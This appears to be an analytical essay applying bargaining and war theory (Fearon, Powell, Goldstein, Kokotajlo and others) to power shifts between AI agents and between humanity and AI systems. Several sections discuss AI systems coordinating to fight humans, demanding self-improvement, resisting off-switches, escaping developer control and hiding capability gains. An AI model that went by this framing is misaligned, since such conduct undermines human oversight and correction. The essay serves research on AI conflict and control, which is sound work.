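Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that such concessions are possible even though each would lead to another. In this model, one state demands a division of territory in each round, and the other accepts or fights. The odds in a fight depend on how much territory each held in the previous round. If small transfers change the odds only slightly, the states never fight, because the first state can always find a demand modest enough that the second would rather accept it than fight.

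The peace may be unpleasant for the state that gives up territory. Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The state making the demands then gains c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup> of the territory in every round, where c is the other state's cost of fighting and δ is the discount factor. If c equals one round's total benefits and δ is 0.9, the gain is 1% of the territory per round. If the other state starts with half the territory, it disappears in about fifty rounds without a fight. The gains are smaller when the states are more patient.

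Whether the process stops depends on how strongly the odds respond to small changes near an even split. If they respond weakly, as when defence is easy, almost any starting point leads to a stable and fairly equal division. If they respond strongly, the state with the early lead eliminates or nearly eliminates the other. Neither outcome involves open conflict, so a risk framework that counts only open conflicts would miss both.

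The result changes if a small transfer can cause a jump in the odds of winning a war, as when a state gains a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war between patient states. Powell shows that this depends on treating the cost of war as a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of all future benefits, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause war.

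Powell also disputes Fearon's requirement that the prize be divisible, because the sides could hold a lottery for it with the same odds as a fight. In the earlier one-round example, a fight is worth 50 to one side and 30 to the other, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40. The loser might refuse to hand over the prize, however, so the obstacle is another commitment problem.

### Limiting, hiding or obstructing the shift

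A rising agent that expects an attack might prefer to stay weaker. In the three-round example, suppose it accepts only part of its update, so that the declining agent's chance of winning falls to 40% rather than 30%. The later rounds are then worth 70 to the declining agent, which needs 100 more to accept peace, exactly the amount in the first round. The rising agent gives up that round and keeps 130 of the remaining 200, which is more than the 110 it could expect from a fight.

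In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) turned this idea into a general result. In his model, states bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. If those sources are freely divisible and transferable, states with full information never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state doesn't have to promise restraint, because it no longer has the strength to break such a promise. Chadefaux's historical examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their fleets. The treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

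Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which this can fail:

- Some strengths, such as knowledge, training and experience, are usually impossible to give up. He thinks that this is less serious than it looks for states, since knowledge wins few wars without material resources.
- Some come in large units. A first nuclear weapon is an example, and half of one is no use as a compromise.
- If the same thing is both valuable and a source of power, a rising side that cares little about the future may refuse the large concession that a more patient declining side demands today.

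The first condition may be a bigger obstacle for AI agents than for states. An owner can hand back processors or revoke a permission, but another party will struggle to confirm that nobody kept a copy of a useful method. Restricting the hardware the method runs on would follow Chadefaux's reasoning.

Agreements of this kind also require the other side to see the change coming. Suppose the rising agent chooses whether to improve, which reduces its payoff by 20. If it doesn't improve, the odds stay the same, and it can expect 130 from the three rounds when it makes the offers. If it does, and the declining agent sees the investment and attacks at once, the investor gets only 110 − 20 = 90. The visible threat of an attack therefore keeps the peace by making it better for the rising agent not to invest.

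A hidden investment is more tempting. A declining agent that suspects nothing accepts 60 in the first round, and the investor collects 40 then and 150 later, for a total of 170 after deducting the investment. But the declining agent can work this out too. Its rival gains from investing if it never attacks and loses if it always does, so neither policy is stable. It may therefore attack some rivals that have done nothing and spare others that have secretly improved. Such a fight comes from uncertainty as much as from the power shift. Chadefaux argues that states may quietly abandon visible arms programmes because they expect a hostile response. The historical record would then contain few of the most dangerous shifts, and a tally of wars that followed large shifts would be hard to interpret.

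The declining side could also use resources to slow its rival down, which Schram analysed as "hassling" in a 2021 model of low-level conflict. Suppose the declining agent in the example could obstruct the update so that its chance fell to 45% and then 30%. It would then get as much as 180 without a fight, so it could spend up to 10 on obstruction and still do no worse than by attacking. Such spending is harder to justify if it never ends. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which one side could deter the other forever but would lose less by fighting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

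*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) examines a more unusual tactic, in which a rising economy deliberately uses trade barriers to limit its business with a declining one. The barriers do not slow the power shift, but they make a trade war less worthwhile because the winner would capture a smaller market.

In the three-round example, suppose a barrier reduces the value of each round from 100 to 60 until the rising agent removes it, and a fight would make the barrier permanent. Fighting now is then worth only 0.6 × 180 − 10 = 98 to the declining agent. If it waits, the rising agent will remove the barrier after the shift, and the later rounds will still be worth 50 to the declining agent. It needs 48 from the first round to match the value of fighting, and that round is worth 60, so the peace holds. The rising agent ends up with 162 and the declining agent with 98, compared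 with 110 and 170 after an early fight without the barrier. Together they lose 40 to the barrier in the first round, twice the 20 they would have lost in that early fight, so peace is a poor measure of how well they have done.

Liu and Wen concede that assuming war permanently destroys the unrealised gains may seem too strong. They say the result still holds if war makes later gains sufficiently less likely. Two companies might delay connecting their agents' systems for the same reason, but only if a dispute would end the prospect of connecting them later.

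### Goldstein's application to humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies the theory, originally about states, to humans and AI systems, with humanity as the declining side. Humanity can expect AI systems to grow stronger, so it has a reason to doubt that they will keep any bargain they accept today. In the basic version of this argument, humans are the side with a motive for a preventive attack.

He gives three reasons to expect a power shift. The first is scaling, the finding that language models become more accurate by predictable amounts as developers use more data and computing power. The second is that some models have suddenly gained new abilities, going from failing a task to doing it well with only a modest increase in scale. The third is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same job faster.

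According to the theory, steady scaling and abilities that appear suddenly are not equally dangerous. Steady scaling resembles the gradual decline in the second row of the table. If each step is small compared with the losses a fight would cause, the two sides can keep revising the terms. Abilities that appear suddenly resemble the third and fourth rows, but a jump that nobody expects can't provoke anyone beforehand.

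An uncertain jump in capability can lead to war, however, because Powell's condition uses the expected shift. The declining side only needs an estimate of how likely the jump is. Suppose its 60% chance of winning might drop to 20% next round or might not change. In the three-round example, the later rounds are worth 30 to it after a drop and 110 otherwise. If it thinks the drop is more likely than not, their expected value is below the 70 it needs to prefer peace, so it fights.

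Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 result to support the view that discontinuous jumps are especially dangerous. But that result is about transfers the two sides agree on, and most scaling happens whether or not anyone makes a bargain. A smooth change from outside the bargain can still cause a fight if enough of it happens within one round, meaning the time between one chance to fight or renegotiate and the next. A month-long improvement is sudden for parties that renegotiate once a year but gradual for parties that do so every hour, although the hourly parties also have much less to hand over in compensation each round.

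The 1996 model better fits two disputes that Goldstein expects to be about power itself. AI systems might want a right to improve themselves, because greater ability would help them achieve almost any goal. Humans might want an off-switch, which would weaken any system that accepted it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since allowing a limited amount would also allow a limited shift in power.

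This conclusion is too strong if people can permit self-improvement in small steps and check each one. Fearon found that two sides can bargain over a limited shift in power, and that bargaining breaks down only when the shift is a jump. The worrying improvements are those that cross a threshold, such as an AI gaining the ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. But even when the steps are small enough to avoid a fight, the side that makes the concessions may eventually lose everything. An off-switch is harder to divide than self-improvement because at a critical moment it either works or doesn't, though the parties could still bargain over which systems it covers and who may use it.

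Goldstein mainly proposes capping power shifts. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing recursive self-improvement by restricting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. The theory supports the emphasis on speed, since the declining agent in the table accepts a fall to 30% in two steps but not in one. Under the theory, a cap could also benefit the rising side, as in the example where the rising agent gains by accepting only part of its update.

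Capping AI capabilities differs from arms control between states because a rising state controls its own growth, while AI systems depend on people to build, train and supply them. For now, humanity, as the declining side, could impose a cap without the AI systems' agreement. This would be closer to hindrance than to a treaty, and easier than obstructing a foreign rival. But humanity would have to act as one party, and a company that stopped would fall behind a competitor that didn't. A cap therefore also requires an agreement among the people who own the AI systems.

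### How well the model fits AI systems

The AI side may not be a single party. Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight a war without a government, as long as they could make enough collective decisions to gather serious power. He suggests they could do this through online votes, pooled digital money or a very large AI-run corporation. Even loosely organised systems might wage something like a guerrilla campaign. He thinks the analysis applies to one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones, because it depends more on the structure of the game than on that of the players.

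That is more convincing for fighting than for making deals, because a deal needs someone who can accept terms on behalf of everyone who might break them. Goldstein also proposes keeping AI systems from coordinating, for instance by building them on different designs, and compares uncoordinated systems to a mob of twenty that can't overpower a man with six bullets because nobody organises the rush. Preventing coordination might well reduce the systems' chance of winning, but it would also remove anyone humans could negotiate with.

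Divisions within one side can cause a fight even if the balance between the two sides does not change. Powell models a state with a ruling faction and a rival faction. Suppose the state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war destroys a tenth of a prize worth 100. A united state would accept anything above 54, and its opponent would concede up to 64, so they could reach a deal. Now suppose the state is divided, and whichever faction holds power gives the other a fifth of what the state gets and keeps the rest. If the ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory, it will demand about 80, which is more than the opponent would concede. A government or company that expected to gain authority from a confrontation with AI systems could be in a similar position.

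Two agents that negotiate for two businesses raise fewer problems of this kind, since it is clear who the parties are. But each agent's owner decides whether to go to court or cancel the contract, so the relevant expectations may be the owner's. The owner may know about next month's update when the agent does not.

Goldstein leaves out cases where one side is vastly stronger, but the model covers the period before that. The danger of a preventive fight is greatest while the declining agent is still strong and expects to lose that strength quickly. Once it is weak, the model predicts peace, on terms that may be very bad for it, because the rising agent can easily offer it as much as it would gain by fighting. In the three-round example, an agent with a 36% chance of winning values a fight at 98, and the rising agent can concede that much in the first round alone, even if the declining agent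 receives nothing afterwards.

All these calculations assume that a fight settles matters permanently, which may be the assumption that fits AI agents least well. If a first-round victory decided only that round and the update still arrived, fighting would be worth 50 immediately and another 50 later. The declining agent would then need only 50 from the first round to keep the peace, because fighting early would not prevent the shift. An attack that takes an agent offline for a day probably has only a temporary effect like this, because the agent's owner can restart it from a copy.

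A fight can have lasting effects without eliminating anyone. Suppose it destroys the hardware that the rising agent's update was due to run on, so that the odds stay at 60% whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 50 at once and 110 later, and the declining agent needs 110 from the first round, so it again chooses to fight. A court order that bars the rising agent's owner from using certain data could have the same effect, as could an exclusive contract that shuts it out of a market. Whether a power shift gives an agent a reason to fight therefore depends on how long the effects of winning would last, as well as how likely the agent is to win.

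Models of war differ on whether fighting ends the bargaining. In Fearon's 1996 paper, war eliminates the loser, but he reports very similar results when war only changes who holds which territory and bargaining continues. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, treats warfare as a costly form of bargaining and finds that fully informed states may fight even under assumptions that favour peace. Peace is also a possible outcome in that model, and Powell considers such results a weak explanation of war unless there is a convincing reason why the states would settle on the worse outcome.

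## Agreements made before a change in strength

The declining agent in the three-round example fought because it expected its partner to abandon the agreed terms after the update. But growing stronger doesn't always give an agent a reason to break a promise. It may still gain more from the deal than from leaving, or it may lose too much by leaving. How much relative strength can change before an agreement fails depends on why the agents keep it.

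### Agreements that no one enforces

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who agree on future wages but can't enforce the agreement in court. The worker can leave at any time for the market wage, which varies randomly, and the firm can hire someone else at that wage. Their contract is *self-enforcing* if neither side ever has a reason to break it. Both can gain from a wage that varies less than the market's, because the worker dislikes an unsteady income and the firm doesn't mind risk.

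In the best contract of this kind, each market wage has a range of contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same unless the market moves so far that the wage falls outside the new range. It then changes by the smallest amount that brings it back in, which is just enough to keep the party that is tempted to leave.

In a later survey, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), the same two economists add a cost of quitting. The worker stays as long as

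V ≥ χ − C,

where V is the value of the rest of the contract, χ is what the worker could get elsewhere and C is the cost of quitting. A matching condition applies to the firm. If no terms satisfy both conditions, the contract ends.

People with fluctuating incomes can insure each other in a similar way. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that two sufficiently patient people will eventually share their risks fully, even though neither can commit to it. An example in a 1993 forerunner of the article shows why patience matters. In each period, one of two people, chosen with equal probability, receives an income of 1 and the other receives nothing. Each values consumption at its square root. If the one with the income refuses to share, sharing ends permanently. When each period counts half as much as the one before, sharing equally is worth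 1.41 to that person and refusing is worth 1.50, so they refuse. If each period counts 60% as much, sharing is worth 1.77 and refusing is worth 1.75, so they share.

Patience helps in this model because anyone who is rich will be poor again. An agent that grows permanently stronger won't be weak again, so patience gives it no reason to stay. If it receives 50 a round and could get 60 elsewhere in every future round, it will want to leave the agreement no matter how patient it is.

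Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, tested the theory on data from three Indian villages, where households support each other without written contracts. They allowed for a direct penalty for breaking an arrangement, such as a reprimand from the village council. The model fully explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income. It did worse at explaining lasting differences between households, because the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted. Perhaps people with better alternatives don't use that advantage as fully as the theory assumes, and software agents may or may not show the same restraint.

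### A penalty that an agent can outgrow

Suppose two agents earn 100 a round by working together and split it equally. The first could earn 30 a round elsewhere and the second 20. An update then permanently raises what the first could earn elsewhere to 60, while the second's figure stays at 20. The equal split fails because it gives the first agent only 50. A split of 60 to 40 can replace it, since the first agent would no longer gain by leaving and the second would still get twice what it could earn elsewhere.

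The declining agent loses 10 a round, but it has no reason to break off the deal before the update, since it would get only 20. In the three-round example it had a better alternative, a fight it would probably win.

A penalty for leaving could have kept the equal split in place. If the rising agent lost 10 a round by leaving, its outside option after the update would be worth 50 instead of 60, the same as its share. But if a second update raised the outside option to 80, leaving would be worth 70 after the penalty, and the equal split would fail. Each division in the table is the equal split, changed as little as possible.

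| Rising agent's outside option | Its share must be (no penalty) | New split | Its share must be (penalty of 10) | New split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 to 80 | 50–50 | 20 to 80 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 60 to 80 | 60–40 | 50 to 80 | 50–50 |
| 80 | exactly 80 | 80–20 | 70 to 80 | 70–30 |
| 90 | no share works | Agreement ends | exactly 80 | 80–20 |

In the last row, the agents would earn 110 apart but only 100 together. The penalty keeps them in an agreement that they would do better to end, perhaps with the rising agent paying the other to release it.

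Two agents who fix a penalty for leaving when they sign an agreement have to guess how much their relative power will change. They could instead set the penalty as a fraction of what the departing agent earns elsewhere. If it could earn 80, a penalty of three-eighths would leave it with 50, just enough to preserve the equal split. But if it could earn 100, it would keep 62.5 and leave. A penalty of everything above 50 would always be large enough on paper, but someone would still have to measure those earnings and collect the money from an agent that had become much stronger.

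A one-off fine, like a one-off loss from fighting, matters less to a more patient agent. A single fine of 100 is equivalent to losing 10 every round if each round counts 90% as much as the one before, and to losing 5 every round if each counts 95% as much.

The smallest-change rule is also less certain to hold for AI agents than for workers. Thomas and Worrall derive it from the worker's wish for a steady income. Two agents that care only about their total earnings have no such reason to stop at 60–40 after the first update. Both would keep to the deal if the rising agent received any share between 60 and 80, so a hard bargainer might leave its partner with barely more than 20.

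### Promises across versions

In the wage models, the same party makes a promise and later decides whether to keep it. With AI agents, an update can leave that decision to a different model. When the café chain's purchasing agent agrees to a price in March and the provider replaces the agent's model in April, the new model has to decide whether to honour the price.

A self-enforcing agreement has an advantage here because it does not depend on the successor feeling bound by its predecessor's promises. The successor will keep a deal that serves its goals, as long as it knows the deal exists and wants roughly what its predecessor wanted. Promises that the successor would prefer to break are harder to secure.

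Continuity of identity does little by itself to make an agent keep promises it made before its strength changed. A model's name and parameters can change independently, and its owner may run twenty copies at once. Continuity helps mainly through reputation, which works only if others can connect the successor with the broken promise and the successor needs their trust. An agent that gains a lot of power may need that trust less.

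Readable code could let an agent check a partner's commitments before relying on them. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues give the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get a payoff of 2 each, whereas two programs that never cooperate get 1 each.

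If a developer updated one copy of CliqueBot, even by changing one harmless line, the two programs would no longer match and each player's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. A more tolerant program could cooperate with any updated version that it can prove will keep the promise. But proving how a large neural network will behave is much harder than comparing two files. The proof would also cover only the version the partner examined, so the partner would need assurance that nobody had altered the model since.

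Third-party enforcement avoids some of this, because a court or an escrow agent can look at what happened instead of predicting it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds on commitments that others can verify afterward. In one version, the parties settle a dispute by playing a substitute "token game", and a rule they fixed beforehand converts its result into an outcome for the real dispute. An outsider could then compare what each party did with what the rule required. This would work even if one party had changed its model in the meantime, provided the outsider could still punish it.

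A *principal who remains liable* is probably the most practical safeguard for commercial agents. If the contract is between the café chain and the supplier, the chain owes the agreed price whichever model negotiates for it next month, just as it would after replacing a purchasing manager. The supplier then has to judge the chain's solvency and the courts, which it knows how to do, rather than the inner workings of an unfamiliar model. However, the chain may deny that its agent had authority to agree, and damages may be smaller than its gain from breaking the contract. An owner whose agent makes it very rich can also become too rich for a fixed sum to deter it, as the agent did in the example.

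A developer might instead try to make each version pass the promise on. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a chain in which an AI system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. They doubt that anyone could make this work, since developers can't reliably steer even one generation of systems. A working chain would also be dangerous, because people need to be able to correct an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and the mechanism could preserve a bad promise indefinitely as well as a good one.

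### Committing too early

An agent might want to commit itself early if a power shift could make promises harder to make or keep. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that rushing to commit can lead to disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, and so ignore how they came to face their current choices. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters more. When two such agents interact, each therefore wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same time they crash.

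The relevant order is the one in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. Both agents therefore have a reason to commit while they still know little, although together they would do better to learn more first.

Even agents that only want to prevent bullying can come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, the second system can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. Under the Nash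 solution, they get 50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first system gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each adopted the standard that favours it, their claims would add up to about 117, and each would see the other as a bully it had committed to punish.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could make dangerous commitments, because the incentive to hurry acts before they have had time to learn to choose better ones. He also argues that brutal threats, though rare among people, could be more common among AI systems, because software can bind itself by changing its code and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument also depends on how easily agents can make commitments that others will believe. This may be hard, since an agent can't easily prove anything about its partner's next version.

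A power shift could make the race worse, because a declining agent has a reason to lock in its share while its position is still strong. Doing so could leave it worse off. In the two-agent example, suppose the declining agent had irrevocably committed to accept no less than 45. After the first update the rising agent needs 60, so the two cannot agree, and the declining agent gets 20 instead of the 40 it could have had. A commitment to accept whatever remains after the partner gets the value of its outside option would have preserved the deal, but it would also have encouraged the partner to exaggerate that option.

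The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, describes a conflict that could arise even between equally strong systems. Each of two AI systems can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. They could promise to give way if this happened, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

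DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, places such commitments in a sequence. Two agents, Alice and Bob, will eventually bargain by means of programs that set their demands and what each will do if the talks fail. Bargaining starts once each knows which single program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent can do one of three things at any moment:

- commit to some constraint on its future program, and try to let the other agent verify it;
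- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for instance by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent can therefore make partial commitments early and choose its full program after learning more. It might promise to follow impartial norms in bargaining, or hand its later decisions to a successor with particular goals, without yet naming a demand. If Alice can't yet commit to the sophisticated program she wants, it can also make sense for her to refuse to learn what Bob has done, so that he gains nothing by committing first. This is risky because Bob can do the same.

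Unlike the fixed-power models, DiGiovanni's allows the agents' capabilities to change before bargaining, either through their own efforts or for outside reasons. It doesn't assume that the agents predict each other accurately or settle on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, and it leaves out the decisions of human developers. So far it is a framework for posing questions, and DiGiovanni hasn't yet worked out what happens when both agents expect one of them to become stronger. Assuming full credibility also excludes the main reason a declining agent would worry, which is that the other agent might not keep its commitments.

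### Making failed bargains less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever programs they originally used. The agents keep their original demands and change only what happens when those demands clash, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates one method, *renegotiation*, with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. Because these demands are incompatible, the second agent would by default trigger a doomsday device. Each agent could instead use a program that keeps the same demand but replaces the worst outcome with a less destructive contest if the other agent's program has the same feature.

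Another method uses a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. For this to work, the agent must give in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one, and its opponent must find the new threat easier to carry out. The opponent then has no reason to change how much it demands, and any threat it carries out causes less harm.

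For agents to accept such an offer, each has to want to make the change itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes renegotiation programs that agents would choose individually. Macé and colleagues explain the idea with two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Suppose both commit to demanding all of it. Under the renegotiation programs, each is sure to get at least 0, which is what it would get from the least favourable efficient deal, conceding the whole territory. A better fallback helps both countries if bargaining fails and makes no difference if it succeeds, provided that neither changes its demands because of the fallback.

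This guarantee holds only if the agents commit independently and each is certain that the other's commitments are genuine. They must also know each other's possible strategies and payoffs, although Macé and colleagues expect that researchers could relax this condition. Finally, the agents' beliefs must meet some mild requirements. For instance, an agent can't expect its partner to bargain more aggressively merely because the agent has offered to renegotiate.

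The Center on Long-Term Risk considers surrogate goals especially uncertain. They are meant to make failed negotiations less dangerous, but agents may then start with higher demands, much as insured drivers may take more risks. An agent might therefore insist that its partner's demands stay the same whether or not it adopts a surrogate goal, and researchers have not settled how to define or check this. Agents may also have to adopt surrogate goals before they make other bargaining commitments. A developer could unintentionally prevent an AI system from adopting one by forbidding it from ever changing its values without human approval, because a war might leave no human able to give that approval.

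For a declining agent, these methods reduce the damage from a clash but do not restore its share. If it expects to concede nearly everything later, a guarantee that it will do no worse than if it conceded everything helps it little. Macé and colleagues also mention Powell's substitute for war, a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the three-round example, a lottery held today for all 300 units would give the declining agent 180 on average and the rising agent 120, so both would prefer it to a fight. But if the rising agent lost, it could still refuse to honour the result after its update.

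### Agreeing in advance to shift priorities

Parties can also write future changes into the agreement itself. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two parties who build or buy a machine to act for both of them. Critch proves that if the parties hold different beliefs, giving each party's interests a fixed weight generally leaves some possible gains unused. In an efficient agreement, the machine gives more priority over time to whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

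In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The agreement is in effect a bet, and both accept it because each expects to win.

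More generally, a party's weight after a series of observations is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to those observations. With equal starting weights, one red reading moves the weights to nine to one in Alice's favour. Small differences also build up. If one party gives 60% to each of ten observations and the other gives 50%, the first ends with about 86% of the weight.

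Such a shift in the weights could look like a takeover to someone who saw only the final weights, yet both parties wanted it at the start. A party gains weight when the beliefs it held at signing predict events better than the other party's did. If it becomes a better forecaster later, it gains no extra weight unless the agreement provides for that. If the two parties agree about the future from the start, the weights never change, so Critch's result gives a declining party no compensation for a power shift that both foresee.

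Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one may have seen evidence the other lacks, and might trade that information for more influence. Either may misreport its beliefs or exaggerate its outside option. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both parties do better than they would without a deal, which Critch lists as a problem for later work. It also doesn't cover a party that loses the bet and wants to withdraw. After the ten observations, the party with 14% of the weight might prefer to switch the machine off, so an efficient agreement may still need someone to enforce it.

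### A state that expects a decisive lead

Patell and Guest consider how a rising state could reassure its rivals when no court has authority over it. They ask what the United States could do if other countries feared that advanced AI would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the lasting ability to get its way by any means of power. Such an advantage may not be technically possible, but rivals may be tempted to attack first if they believe that it is coming and that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. A policy of *restraint* would try to convince them that the United States would not use the advantage this way.

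In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose an early war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive United States would gain 80 by exploiting its advantage.

A government can't prove its good intentions here by spending money. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 100 because avoiding war also preserves its chance to gain 80, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. Recurring costs don't work either if the government must pay them whatever it does later.

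*Tying hands* means accepting a cost that arises only if the government breaks its word, such as a damaged reputation. In the example, that cost would have to be at least 80. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation could be worth so much. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefits, and a dominant state may no longer care what others think. As with the two-agent penalty, but on a larger scale, the power that gives the state a reason to break its promise also makes the penalty seem smaller.

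Escrow would put something more tangible at stake. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But a deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. They acknowledge that governments would be very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

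The most secure promise would remove the option of breaking it. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival later. One possibility is weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to verify that these weapons work as described, that nobody can trick them into falsely detecting an attack, and that the United States has not secretly built others without the restriction. Promises about AI models would be similarly hard to verify, because rivals would have to inspect the known systems and also be sure that no hidden ones exist. Even an AI system that refuses to design weapons might contribute to research that later makes them possible.

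A state's intentions can change as well as its strength. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in an early war and 100 if the United States later exploited its advantage. If the advantage is certain to arrive, the rival prefers to attack early when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%. It could think this even if it fully trusts the present government, because an election or a change of mind could alter US intentions. The calculation applies only if the promised penalty would not restrain the later leaders. In the same model, a penalty larger than their gain from exploitation would deter even an aggressive government.

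Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which a rival is uncertain. In an example with the same numbers, a rival sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 30% chance that it would then exploit it. The combined risk of 15% is below the threshold for an attack. Diplomacy, clear rules for using AI within government, and stronger oversight by Congress might therefore help even if none of them would bind a determined leader. Some of these steps could also alarm a rival. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead it to think that such weapons are close. Restraint might not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

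## When a change in strength gives a reason to attack first

An agent that can't rely on promises of restraint may consider striking before a change in relative power works against it. It might be in decline, fear an imminent attack, or hold a lead that it will soon lose. Different changes in capability contribute to these motives, and a measure that weakens one motive can strengthen another.

### Three motives

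The declining agent in the three-round bargaining example attacked preventively. An agent has a stronger motive to do this when it can foresee a large, lasting change in the other side's favor, such as an announced update that only the other side will receive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the main way a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to war. By AGI he means AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people and can improve itself. A state that feared losing the race might attack its rival's chip factories, power supply or researchers.

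An agent can have a reason to attack pre-emptively even when relative power hasn't shifted. Suppose two trading firms' agents both acquire a tool that can lock the other agent out of its accounts within seconds. Their relative power is unchanged, but each now has more to gain by attacking first and more to lose by waiting. Faster attacks and better concealment strengthen this motive even when both sides acquire them at the same time.

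An agent with a temporary lead has just grown stronger and expects others to catch up. Strictly speaking, its attack would also be preventive, since its relative power is about to fall, but this attacker is ahead, and its own recent gain created the opportunity. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. This motive is strongest when the lead comes from a private breakthrough that others will copy within months, because a lasting lead gives no reason to hurry.

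A single upgrade can produce all of these motives. If one agent will receive a powerful hacking tool in June and its rival will receive the same tool in September, the rival has a preventive motive to attack in May, and the first agent has a reason to attack in July, while it is ahead. Both agents can work this out, so either might attack at any point because it thinks the other is about to.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

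The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the logic of pre-emption with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may suspect the householder thinks so, which gives each a reason to shoot in self-defence.

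A simple game shows how much trust the two sides need. Two agents decide at the same time whether to hold back or attack, and the table gives one agent's payoffs.

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attack | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Neither agent wants to attack an opponent that is certain to hold back, because attacking is then worth 0.3 and holding back is worth 0.4. If an agent instead gives probability *q* to the other holding back, then holding back is worth 0.4*q* and attacking is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Holding back is worth at least as much as attacking only if *q* is 50% or more.

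Suppose an upgrade raises the payoff from a surprise attack from 0.3 to 0.38. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both, but the expected payoff from attacking is now 0.38*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so restraint requires about 83% confidence that the opponent will also hold back. The required confidence rises steeply because the penalty for wrongly attacking a peaceful opponent has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.02, while the penalty for wrongly trusting a hostile one is still 0.1.

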